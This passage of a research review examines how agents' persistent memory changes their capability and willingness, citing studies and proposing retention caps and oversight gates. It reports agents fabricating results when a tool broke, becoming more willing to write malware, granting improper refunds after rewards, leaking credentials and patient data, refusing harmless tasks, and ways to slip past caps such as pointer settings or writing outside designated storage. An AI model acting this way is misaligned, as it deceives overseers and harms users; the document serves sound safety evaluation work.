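Automatic memory matched participants' wishes better than the shared file did, but it led to lower task scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that automatic summaries and the 50-item limit removed details the agent could have reused, such as how to debug a particular environment. The shared file kept these details, although participants gradually lost track of what it contained. If so, some of what improved performance was the kind of technical detail that developers had said in interviews they did not want. The rating of how well memory matched participants' wishes also covers only stored items, so a short store that lacked something important could still score well.

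The experiment is weaker evidence that memory itself helped. MemoSync users scored higher even in their first session, when the agent had no earlier session to draw on, so at least part of their advantage must have come from something else, such as reviewing the requirements more carefully. The researchers also ran the agent without accumulated memory to check how difficult the tasks were, and it scored about 50%. That is close to the scores with automatic memory and with the shared file, though the comparison is rough because participants had to describe the requirements in their own words.

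Nine developers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One thought the system should save a variable-naming preference immediately, without asking for confirmation. Another liked carrying requirements into a new project without repeating them, and a third valued how information moved between sessions running at the same time. The last two comments concern continuity rather than style.

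Programmers are unusual because their work involves many procedures that an agent can reuse. People who use a general assistant to write messages or plan meals might care more about style and personal facts, and they might also want it to remember less. Pulipaka and colleagues cite research by Zhang et al. (2025) in which users were concerned about language models retaining private information.

### Testing whether an item is personal

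Labels such as "preference" or "personal" are unreliable, so an evaluator could instead test whether an item suits only one user by giving it to another user's agent and seeing whether it helps. The director's layout preference should be useless to a colleague who wants a different layout, and may make the colleague's reports worse. The tracing procedure should help anyone whose totals don't match.

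The result can be expressed as the share of an item's benefit that carries over to another user:

$$T = \frac{v(\text{another user's item}) - v(\text{no item})}{v(\text{own item}) - v(\text{no item})}$$

$v$ is the success rate, and the formula applies only if a user's own item helps. A result near 1 means the item is about as useful to other people as to its owner, so it is not personal. A result near 0 means it helps only its owner, and a negative result means it harms others.

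*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with four synthetic users, each defined by a mix of subjects and a sequence of 200 tasks. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to search for suitable tools among hundreds and combine their results. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the logs and updated two lists of at most ten lessons each, one from successes and one from failures.

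For the cross-user test, the researchers chose the two users with the least in common. One mainly asked about email and news, and the other about games and music. They gave each user's agent the lessons from the other user's completed sequence. These lessons stayed fixed in one condition, while in another the agent kept updating them as it worked. The results below are averages over both directions of the swap.

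| Lessons available to the agent | Correct final answers | Suitable tools found | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 79.0% | 6.2 |
| The user's own | 78.0% | 82.1% | 5.6 |
| The other user's, fixed | 75.0% | 79.3% | 6.4 |
| The other user's, then updated | 78.5% | 82.1% | 5.6 |

With fixed lessons, $T$ is 3.0/6.0, or 0.5, for correct answers, so half the benefit carried over to a user with very different tasks. The agent took slightly more steps with the other user's fixed lessons than with none, so the time savings did not carry over. Once the agent could update the other user's lessons, it did about as well as with the user's own.

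In one task where such lessons helped, the user wanted a fact about the number 42, links to resources on diversity and inclusion, and an example sentence with the word "excellent". Without memory, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary tool, and invented links to the resources. With memory, it searched separately for each part and found tools for all three. Dividing up a request this way is useful whoever the user is.

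The evidence is limited because the test involved only two users and one model. The 3-point gain from fixed lessons amounts to about 11 or 12 tasks. A gain of similar size was statistically significant in the main experiment, but that experiment covered all four users and 720 tasks, about twice as many tasks as the cross-user test. The result supports the expectation that procedures learned from one user help others. Because the synthetic users had no tastes of their own, it does not test whether one user's preferences fail to help others.

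A full test would use pairs of people who do the same work but have different preferences. If their work differs, a general procedure may look personal because only one of them needs it, which may be why half the benefit disappeared in the experiment. If they share a preference, it will look general. The two users should also work in different organizations, because a note about a shared company database would help both.

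An item might also fail the test in its original form but help once a model has rewritten it. When MemoSync moves a memory between projects, it removes details specific to the source, then adapts the rest to the destination. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a rule tied to one company's billing service becomes the general lesson never to trust submitted totals, which then applies to the online shop. An evaluator who tested only the original wording could mistake such a rule for something specific to one user. To avoid this, the evaluator could let the second agent's model adapt each item before the test.

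## State that changes willingness rather than ability

Stored material can also make an agent more willing to do things it could already do. Suppose the finance director asks the sales agent to delete some refunds from the ledger to make the quarter look better. In January the agent refuses. By June its store is full of runs in which it made two totals match, and it deletes the refunds. It had the skill and permission all along. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' terms, its propensity changed but its capability did not. The flattery that personal memories can cause is also a change in propensity.

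An evaluator who counts only completed harmful tasks would record a failure in January and a success in June, and could mistake the difference for a new skill. The January result would also be poor evidence for an inability argument, since a refusal doesn't show whether the agent can do the task.

### Separating refusals from ability

The share of harmful tasks that an agent completes, $h$, is the product of two quantities:

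$$h = a \times s$$

Here $a$ is the share of tasks the agent attempts (one minus its refusal rate), and $s$ is its success rate on those tasks. The table uses invented numbers for an agent that receives the same 100 harmful tasks with each of three stores.

| Store (invented numbers) | Refused | Attempted | Completed | Success among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Store A | 20 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
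| Store B | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Both stores double the number of completed harmful tasks. With store A, the agent attempts twice as many tasks but is no more likely to succeed at each one. With store B, it refuses as often as before but succeeds twice as often when it tries.

Real results are harder to interpret because the agent may attempt different tasks in each condition. If the 40 extra tasks it attempts with store A are harder than the first 40, its success rate among attempts could fall even though its ability is unchanged. A paired test on only the tasks it attempts in both conditions avoids this. If a fresh agent refuses nearly everything, too few such tasks remain, and evaluators have to measure ability another way, perhaps with harmless tasks that require the same skills or a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. An agent may also comply half-heartedly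 and write code that doesn't work, which would look like a lack of ability.

### Strategies and logs from programming work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured refusals and harmful successes separately. A programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of learning on 50 software repair tasks and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, such as spyware and ransomware, with and without those strategies. In a second experiment, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B could retrieve logs of its successful and failed attempts at short programming exercises. GPT-4o scored each response from 0, for a clear refusal, to 10, for complete malware. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, and any response other than a clear refusal counts as an attempt.

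| Model and stored material | Refused, of 160 | Attempted | Harmful successes | Success among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, none | 159 | 1 | 1 | One attempt only |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, strategies and memories | 87 | 73 | 33 | 45% |
| The same, with a caution about memory | 107 | 53 | 21 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, none | 74 | 86 | 85 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logs | 19 | 141 | 120 | 85% |

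With Qwen2.5-72B, the number of harmful successes grew by a factor of 1.41. The agent attempted 1.64 times as many requests and succeeded 0.86 times as often per attempt, so the whole increase came from fewer refusals. The success rate may have fallen because the 55 extra attempts were on harder requests, so the drop doesn't show that the logs made the agent worse at writing malware.

The same calculation is impossible for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which attempted only one request without memory. Its ability may also have improved, since it solved 60% of 50 repair tasks with its store and 46% without, though some of that gain could be replay if it had learned from these same tasks. The model succeeded 33 times with a store built from ordinary software repairs, but an evaluator who saw only its one success in 160 without memory might have concluded that it could hardly write malware.

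The caution in the third row instructed the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. This restored 20 refusals and prevented 12 harmful successes, while the agent still solved 60% of the repair tasks. The caution changed refusals but not ordinary coding, which suggests that willingness accounts for a good part of the original increase.

This first experiment doesn't show which kind of state caused the effect. The researchers added learned procedures, memories of earlier tasks and a sentence telling the agent to use both for its current task, and that sentence might reduce refusals by itself. The second experiment comes closer to isolating episodic logs, but it had no control with unrelated text of the same length. Refusal rates also vary with the harness. Without memory, Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of the requests in another harness, compared with 46.3% in this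 one. A difference of that size could explain only part of the 34.4-point drop with logs.

Shao and colleagues also set 30 tasks that depended on a broken tool, so an honest agent had to report failure. Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 63.3% of cases without stored research plans and in 73.3% with about 1,300 plans to draw on. GPT-4.1 went from 60.0% to 70.0%. Each increase is only three cases and could be chance, but the design is useful because no stored plan could have repaired the tool and made the agent more able to do the tasks.

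In a simulated customer-service job, an agent, again on Qwen2.5-72B, acted safely until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the exchange. This single event changed its behaviour. By round 60 it had begun to favour refunds whatever the customer asked, although it had been able to issue them since the first round.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience has this effect more widely. They used seven models and two memory systems that store learned procedures. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable workflows from earlier tasks and then stays fixed. ReasoningBank draws lessons from successes and failures and keeps adding to them. The agents gathered experience from ordinary tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then faced harmful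 tasks in similar settings.

With fixed workflows, the share of harmful tasks completed rose by 1.8 to 14.0 percentage points in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. The next table gives results for ReasoningBank and for a control in which the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The browser benchmark has 100 harmful tasks, and the household benchmark has 269.

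| Model | Browser, no memory | Browser, lessons | Browser, longer instructions | Household, no memory | Household, lessons | Household, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
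| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Longer instructions changed the results by about three points at most, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase. This is the best evidence that learned procedures alone can make an agent's behaviour more harmful. It doesn't show that learned procedures are worse than other kinds of state, because the researchers did not test facts, preferences or code in the same way.

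The lessons look harmless. One advised the agent to find and activate key objects, such as lights, before continuing a task. With this lesson in its context window, an agent agreed to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Zhao and colleagues argue that such lessons describe how to finish a task but never when to decline one. In the household setting, agents also behaved less safely when they retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time than when they retrieved one or three.

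However, these success rates don't distinguish refusal from inability. Some evidence comes from annotators who read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into a harmful one and labeled the main cause. In most cases, the lesson had encouraged the agent to act, either with a general routine or with an action that is dangerous only in some settings. In others, it had mainly helped the agent produce its plan in the required format, without which it could not complete the task, so a gain in performance is a better explanation than a loss of caution. This second group made up at most 17.4% of cases in the browser but between 17.9% and 38.9% in the household, depending on the model. The highest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is consistent with 14 of 36 cases.

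### Fixed requests and growing memory

An agent's record can also worsen because its work becomes more sensitive. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox from the period when the company was nearing collapse. The assistant's total violations rose with or without memory. To remove this effect, they kept the test requests fixed and varied only how much history the memory store held.

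The researchers simulated assistants in a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each, and also used Enron mailboxes. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory store and ran the same 40 requests with and without memory. They compared eight memory designs, from a buffer of recent exchanges to systems that search and summarize the whole history. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from the store.

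In the two simulated offices, designs that searched widely reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while the buffer of recent exchanges stayed at about 10–20%. Rates in ordinary use would be lower, because the researchers chose stress-test requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose. Rates still rose when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, so the accumulated content mattered more than its sequence.

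Most of these violations involve neither fewer refusals nor greater skill. In one of the paper's examples, a diabetic patient asks about medication and the assistant carelessly includes details from another diabetic patient's records. The assistant could leak this factual knowledge only because it was in the store.

The comparison also doesn't show which kind of state caused the violations. The designs keep records of past interactions, some raw and some summarized, but they also differ in how long they keep the records and how widely they search them. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse. One summary merged two employees' severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, into a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000. Summaries could plausibly cause harm this way, but eight designs that differ in several respects are too few to isolate the effect.

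A second experiment gives clearer evidence about caution. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agents that work inside a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. In each of 20 tests, the agent's memory held its own note on a workflow that would expose passwords or access keys. The researchers surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes on routine development work. The agent had the same workflow and access every time, but it exposed credentials more often as notes were added, in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tests) on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw.

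The researchers suggest that a longer store may draw attention away from safety instructions, or that routine notes about configurations may make handling credentials seem normal. Adding equally long notes on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Stored experience that makes agents safer

If agents repeat the behaviour recorded in their stores, adding refusals should make them refuse more. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to the lessons from harmless ones. The added experience contained only refusals, only successful harmful actions, or a mixture. Agents given only successful harmful actions became less safe as those actions accumulated. Refusals, alone or in the mixture, prevented most of the increase in harmful behaviour. The researchers found similar patterns with four models.

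The stored refusals also lowered success on harmless tasks, apparently because the agents began to refuse some of those too. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks could wrongly conclude that the store had made the agents less capable. Measuring refusals on harmless tasks would help prevent this mistake.

Some agents resist bad examples in their memory. Shao and colleagues gave models invented records in which customers or patients had rewarded poor decisions. In one set of medical records, patients rated reassurance above being sent to hospital. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Claude Sonnet 4 noted the poor ratings for emergency referrals but still told the user to call an ambulance. In one run of 40 such cases, a judge found 14 unsafe decisions by GPT-5 and 39 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without memory, none of the models made any unsafe decisions.

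Memory doesn't always erode safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, monitored OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and concluded that interacting there may not make the agents less safe. However, they found that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection.

Which way an agent drifts may depend on how its users react. The benchmark *MemEvoBench* (2026) studies this over three rounds, storing each of the agent's responses as a new memory and adding feedback from a simulated user who favours unsafe behaviour. A finance director who thanked the sales agent for refusing to delete refunds would leave a different record in its memory from one who complained.

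## Retention caps aimed at one kind of state

A retention cap limits how much persisted state an agent may keep, for how long, in what form, or for whom. An operator might adopt one so that tests of a model with no persisted state still show reasonably well what the deployed agent can do. Deleting all persisted state after every session would achieve this but would also end personalization. A better cap would remove only the state that adds capability.

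Suppose it is August and the sales agent's store still holds its five items, all written by the end of April. The operator considers five designs:

- A cap on size limits the whole store to 2,000 characters.
- A cap on age deletes every item 90 days after the agent wrote it.
- A cap on kind keeps only items with the label "user preference".
- A cap on form replaces the store with a menu of 40 settings, each with eight choices.
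- A cap on sharing gives every user a separate store.

| Item | Size | Age | Kind | Form | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout preference | Kept | Deleted | Kept | Kept if the menu covers it | Kept for the director |
| Note about refunds | Kept | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Kept for the director |
| Log of the March run | Deleted, too long | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Kept for the director |
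| Reconciliation script | Deleted, too long | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Kept for the director |
| Tracing procedure | Kept | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Kept for the director |

In the table, only the caps on kind and form keep the layout preference and delete the tracing procedure, assuming the operator can apply them without mistakes.

### Caps on size

A size cap removes logs first because they are long, but useful procedures are often short. In SkillsBench, tasks that came with one human-written package gained 18.0 percentage points on average, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that extra packages create overhead or conflicting guidance. A large gain therefore doesn't require a large store, but because the three groups contain different tasks, the comparison doesn't show that removing packages from a large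 set would help. Published packages are small too. Among the approximately 767,000 that the researchers could download, the median package had about 1,800 tokens, including all its files.

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) directly varied how much stored guidance an agent received. They tested ALTK-Evolve, an open-source library that lets an agent learn from its own logs, in AppWorld, where the agent wrote Python to use apps such as email and shopping. After each practice task, the model wrote one to three short lessons. It then merged lessons with the same meaning into guidelines and recorded how many lessons supported each one. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 attempts and merged them into 191 guidelines. The researchers then gave each model different numbers of its own guidelines and tested it on 168 new tasks.

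| Model | Guidelines in the context window | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 53.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, chosen for each task | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2% |

A size cap would have affected these two models differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as it received more guidelines, and it completed 16 more tasks with all of them than with none. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed four more tasks with 24 guidelines than with 199. The researchers treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise, so this gap may be chance, but there is no sign that a limit of 24 would have reduced the model's capability. GLM-5 completed 87.5% of tasks with or without its 72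 guidelines, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 90.5% to 94.6% with 12, the only set the researchers tried with it. An operator who sets a limit by testing one model would therefore have to test again after switching models.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and the researchers compared the configurations on the test tasks, which inflates the best one's score. The set of 12 also differs from the others in more than size, because the model wrote it when the researchers asked for a small set of highly relevant rules. Those rules read well but lost most of the benefit.

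Judging roughly from token counts, the guidelines take up little space. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 263,000 tokens per task over 19.3 steps with all 191 guidelines in its context window, and 148,000 over 18.4 steps without them. The harness resends the guidelines at every step, so they add about 5,600 tokens per step, or 29 each. GPT-5.5's requests in PersonaMem-v3 averaged 5,300 tokens when it worked from a short profile of the user, so a limit that leaves room for such a profile could hold nearly all the guidelines instead. Even the sales agent's limit of 2,000 characters, about 500 tokens, would hold about 17 guidelines, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.1 points from 19.

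An operator also has to decide whether the cap applies to the store or to the context window. The 29 guidelines that worked best for gpt-oss-120b came from a store of 199, from which the harness chose different ones for different tasks. AgentToolkit's *Results*, a page by the project's developers, reports that an agent given only the five most relevant guidelines for each task completed 58.9% of scenarios, up from 50.0%, and 33.3% of hard scenarios, up from 19.1%. A scenario counts as completed only if the agent succeeds at every variant of it. These gains are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, they amount to five scenarios out of 56 and three out of 21. A limit on what the harness loads would still let it choose from a large store, while a limit of five on the store would leave most tasks without relevant guidance.

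If the model selects what to keep, a tight limit also encourages it to keep the densest material, much as Luo and colleagues' model learned to fit its notes into a single file.

### Caps on age

Operators can measure age in different ways. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* mentions rules that delete the oldest item first, delete the item that has gone unused the longest, or forget items as their scores decay. Such rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they don't change which items they delete when later results show that the agent needed those items.

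If the sales agent's 90-day limit runs from the date each item was written, it deletes all five items. The director then has to ask for the layout again, even though it hasn't changed. Most of the interests in PersonaMem-v3 were similarly stable. If the limit ran from the date of last use, it would keep the layout, the note about refunds and the script, because the agent uses them every month. It would delete the March log and, if the totals had matched since spring, the tracing procedure. This is closer to what the operator wants, but only because the procedure is for a rare problem.

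Rarely needed lessons can improve an agent's results. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's 191 guidelines, 144 rested on a single lesson. With only the 47 that had come up more than once, the agent completed 144 of the 168 tasks, and with all 191 it completed 150. Jayaram and colleagues left the single-lesson guidelines in the store when they tested the 47, but the agent worked as if they had been deleted, so the experiment also tests a rule that forgets guidelines that haven't recurred. Under such a rule, the agent would have completed six fewer tasks, which is slightly more than the noise threshold.

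An item can be used often and still be wrong. Under one guideline with many supporting lessons, the agent was to keep requesting pages until it received fewer results than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five results at a time by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about four tasks. A rule that renews an item whenever the agent uses it would have kept the faulty version indefinitely.

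An age cap also has very different effects on slow and busy agents. If an agent writes $r$ lessons a day and the cap deletes each one after $T$ days, the store settles at

$$N = rT$$

lessons. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about two lessons per task. At that rate, an agent that does one task a month would hold about six lessons under a 90-day cap, while one that does ten tasks a day would hold about 1,800. The busy agent would need only 15 days to complete as many tasks as the 147 that produced the full set of guidelines. A 90-day cap would thus protect an inability argument for the sales agent much better than for an agent at a busy help desk.

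The cap depends on dates that a system can easily lose. If a model merges a lesson from March with one from July, the new guideline may carry only the July date. The agent can also reset an item's age, intentionally or not, by copying it before it expires. To prevent both, the harness would have to give each new item the date of its oldest source, but then a preference the director confirmed last week would expire at the same time as her first statement of it.

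Deleting old logs also removes records the operator may need to find out what the agent did. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* recommends keeping such records for monitoring and for explaining an agent's actions. An operator could instead move expired logs to an archive that auditors can read but the agent cannot, so that the agent loses the worked examples without the evidence being destroyed.

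### Caps on kind

A cap on one kind of state comes closest to the operator's aim because it targets the state the operator wants to remove, but it depends on each item being labeled correctly. The framework in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains why this is difficult even for a careful reader. The same sentence can act as a fact when an agent retrieves it as information and as a procedure when the agent retrieves it as an instruction, so a label attached at the time of writing can't settle how the agent will use the text later. For example, "The ledger closes a day later than the database" describes the company's systems, but an agent with two mismatched totals can read it as advice to compare the previous day.

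One record can also contain several kinds of state. The log of the March run includes the queries the agent made, the fact that refunds are in a separate table and perhaps a correction for next time. A filter that works on whole records has to keep or delete the fact and the procedure together. The harness could split each record into single statements before sorting them, but the model that does the splitting might phrase the correction as a preference: "The finance director likes refunds checked first."

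Researchers disagree about how to classify state such as Reflexion's written critiques. A classifier trained on any one of their schemes would learn that scheme's categories, which may not separate state that adds capability from state that doesn't.

Even a low error rate can leave a useful store. If a classifier mistook 5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's guidelines for preferences, about ten of the 191 would survive, twice as many as the agent in AgentToolkit's test received for each task. Repetition makes this worse. Suppose an agent learns the same lesson $k$ times and the classifier lets each copy through with an independent probability $e$. The chance that at least one copy survives is

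$$1 - (1 - e)^k$$

With $e$ at 5% and $k$ at 20, this is 64%. The lessons an agent learns most often are therefore the most likely to escape deletion. The operator could reduce $e$ by deleting every doubtful item, but would then delete more genuine preferences.

Labels can also disappear inside the system. When Jayaram and colleagues turned their pipeline into a product, one version of the merging step rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on. In such a system, a cap on one kind of state would have stopped working without an error message, unless it deleted unlabeled items. The researchers now automatically test whether the counts of supporting lessons survive merging, and a label used for a cap would need the same kind of test.

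Agents' results are too noisy for an operator to replace labels with tests of single items, such as giving an item to another user's agent and measuring whether it helps. Between identical runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the totals of two such runs would typically differ by $\sqrt{32}$, or about six tasks. All 191 guidelines together added 16 tasks, an average of 0.08 each. The operator would need about 18,000 pairs of runs to distinguish an average guideline from chance. Testing items in large groups is feasible, but a group that helps may contain preferences the user wants to keep.

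### Caps on form

An operator can cap the form of stored items without judging what each one means. The milder version bans executable files. The sales agent would lose its reconciliation script, but it could keep the same program as text in a note and copy it into a new file each month. On the shopping site in WebArena, agents with tested programs rewritten as text did almost as well as agents that could run the programs directly. GPT-4o's solver for the Game of 24 was also text in a memory that the model read and copied. To remove such programs, the operator would also have to ban code in text, and even then the agent could describe the algorithm in words.

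The stricter version allows only fixed choices, so its designer knows everything the store can contain. A setting with eight choices holds $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so the menu of 40 holds

$$40 \times \log_2 8 = 120 \text{ bits}$$

A free-text store of 2,000 one-byte characters holds up to $2{,}000 \times 8 = 16{,}000$ bits, about 133 times as much as the menu. Ordinary English holds much less because its letters are partly predictable, but compressed text can come close to the limit. The menu holds only as much as 15 such characters, so it cannot contain the tracing procedure or the script.

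The menu of settings can still make an agent much more capable, because a short entry can point to material elsewhere. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skill packages. Seven settings hold 21 bits, which is enough to give each package its own number because $2^{21}$ is 2,097,152. An agent that can change those settings could store a package's number, look it up in a public list next month, and retrieve the package, whatever its size. The menu could also hold a 15-character password to the archive server.

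An entry can also bring out an ability already in the weights, as the stored Game of 24 solver did for GPT-4o. A menu choice such as "write a program for number puzzles" takes at most three bits and might have produced much of the same improvement. The number of bits limits how many stores are possible, here to $2^{120}$, but not what the agent can do with any one of them, which also depends on its weights, its tools and what it can reach.

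Several restrictions would make pointers harder to use. The operator could write the text for each choice in advance, let only the user change the settings, and show the agent that text instead of the underlying number. An agent could then store a coded message only by persuading the user to choose particular settings. Evaluators could also test the menu much more thoroughly than free text. They could test all 320 single choices and all 49,920 pairs of choices from different settings, but not all $2^{120}$ (about $10^{36}$) full combinations, so they might miss a harmful interaction among many settings.

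The drawback of this control is lost detail. The menu could offer "regional table first" and "amounts in thousands", and perhaps a list of regions the director is responsible for. It couldn't record that the June report still lacks the figures for Spain, or a preference its designer hadn't foreseen. The director would have to supply such details at the start of each session. Someone with harmful aims could paste in a saved procedure the same way, because a cap on the agent's store doesn't apply to files that users keep themselves.

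### Caps on sharing between users

When every user has a separate store, the finance director's agent keeps everything it has learned, but an accountant's agent in the same company has to discover the refunds table for itself. The cap barely affects personalization and prevents some leaks, such as those between patients' records. It affects capability by limiting how quickly experience accumulates, not what kind of experience an agent can keep.

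Giving each user a separate store can make a large difference for people who use an agent rarely. The AppWorld guidelines came from 147 attempts. A user who gives an agent one task a month would take about 12 years to reach that number, while 147 such users with a shared store would reach it in a month. A separate store offers little protection when someone uses an agent all day. A person who wants help with something dangerous could also build up the relevant experience deliberately.

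Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue for a stronger default in which an agent retrieves nothing across users or tasks. Separating tasks would stop the sales agent from applying its tracing procedure to payroll, but it could still use the procedure for the next sales report. The director would also have to repeat her preference for amounts in thousands if she wanted it applied outside the sales report. The paper is a perspective article without experiments, so the size of either loss is unknown.

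Separate stores also make it harder for evaluators to generalize from one agent to another. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* favours giving all agents the same memories in some circumstances, because this makes their behaviour more predictable, and keeping each agent's memories separate in others, because this stops dangerous information from spreading. An operator could combine the two by giving every agent the same reviewed set of procedures and a private store for preferences. Evaluators could then test the shared procedures once, though they would still have to check that new procedures don't collect in the private stores.

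The same paper argues that an agent with internet access can find general information and examples of skills even if they aren't in its store, but that its own history is easier to withhold because nobody else has published it. By this reasoning, a cap on the sales agent's store would be fairly effective against the note about refunds and the March log, but much less effective against a tracing procedure that any accounting guide might contain. A cap also covers only the places the operator has designated as storage, so an agent that can write to project folders or post on websites could leave material there and read it in a later session.

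### A score with two parts

Because a cap has two aims, a single success rate can't show whether it works. Let $v$ be the success rate on tasks whose correct result doesn't depend on the user, and $p$ a score for personalization. Evaluators would measure both with an empty store, a full store and a capped store. The share of the capability gain that the cap removes is

$$R = 1 - \frac{v(\text{capped}) - v(\text{empty})}{v(\text{full}) - v(\text{empty})}$$

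and the share of personalization that it keeps is

$$K = \frac{p(\text{capped}) - p(\text{empty})}{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty})}$$

An ideal cap has $R = 1$ and $K = 1$. Having no cap gives $R = 0$ and $K = 1$, while deleting everything gives $R = 1$ and $K = 0$. If every item contributed equally to its own kind of gain, deleting a random half of the store would give about 0.5 for each. An operator can therefore claim that a cap is selective only if $R + K$ exceeds 1.

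The data from Jayaram and colleagues provide $R$ but not $K$, because AppWorld measures only whether the agent completes its tasks. If we treat their smaller guideline sets as capped stores, $R$ for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 69% with 12 guidelines, 56% with 19 and 38% with 47. For gpt-oss-120b it is −21% with 24 guidelines, so the cap increased the gain it was supposed to remove. These values are imprecise. If the difference in tasks completed between 47 and 191 guidelines is off by up to five either way, the 38% could be anything from 6% to 69%. $R$ is undefined for GLM-5, because its guidelines produced no gain and the formula would divide by zero.

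PersonaMem-v2 gives a rough value of $K$ for a different model, Qwen3-4B, if we treat its short profile as the capped store and its full history as the uncapped one. Assuming the model would score 25% by guessing without any history, $K$ is 30.2/28.8, or 105%. The experiment didn't test capability separately, so it doesn't give $R$. The MemoSync experiment measured both task performance and how well the stored items matched users' wishes, but it found no clear gain from memory that a cap could remove.

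Evaluators would need to measure $R$ after the agent has had time to adapt to the cap and distil its remaining logs. They should also report $v(\text{capped})$, because an agent may be able to do a dangerous task even when $R$ is high.

### Readable, reversible and gated memory

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* proposes four principles for controlling what happens to stored material instead of capping it. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. A store of text files with a separate copy for the operator could meet all four. The researchers concede that memory built this way may be less useful than human memory, in which one event leaves traces in many parts of the brain.

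Barring the agent from editing its notes might do less harm than it seems, since GPT-5.4 did a lot of damage by rewriting its own notes on visual puzzles. But the rule would also stop the sales agent from correcting its note after the company changed how it records refunds. A person would have to make the correction, or the agent would have to add a second note and later work out which one was current, which models often do badly.

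Readable text doesn't make an agent's behaviour obvious. The faulty guideline about pages of results was a clear English sentence, but a reviewer would have needed to know the app's default page size to see the problem. Reviewing also takes time. An agent that does 100 tasks a day and writes two lessons per task would produce about 200 lessons, and a person would need more than three hours to review them at one minute each. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. They recommend limiting what reaches the reviewer. Each write to memory should have a type, a scope, a source and an expiry date, and an old or untrusted item should not influence an important action until someone has verified it.

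Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two mechanisms that act on learning as a whole. Gated adaptation stops an agent from accumulating experience past the point where evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour. With a circuit-breaker, a monitor pauses learning or restores an earlier state when the agent becomes unpredictable or moves towards untested behaviour. To find these limits, evaluators would let copies of the agent learn over many sessions in a sandbox, pausing learning at regular intervals to test what the agent can do and tends to do.

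For the sales agent, the gate might close after 50 reports. The agent would keep using its store but add nothing to it until evaluators had tested the agent with that store in place. The test would replace the out-of-date January result and cover every kind of state that had accumulated, so nobody would have to sort the items. If the test went badly, the operator could restore the store from an earlier date. The director would then lose any preferences she had stated since that date, unless the harness kept them separately, which would bring back the problem of labels.

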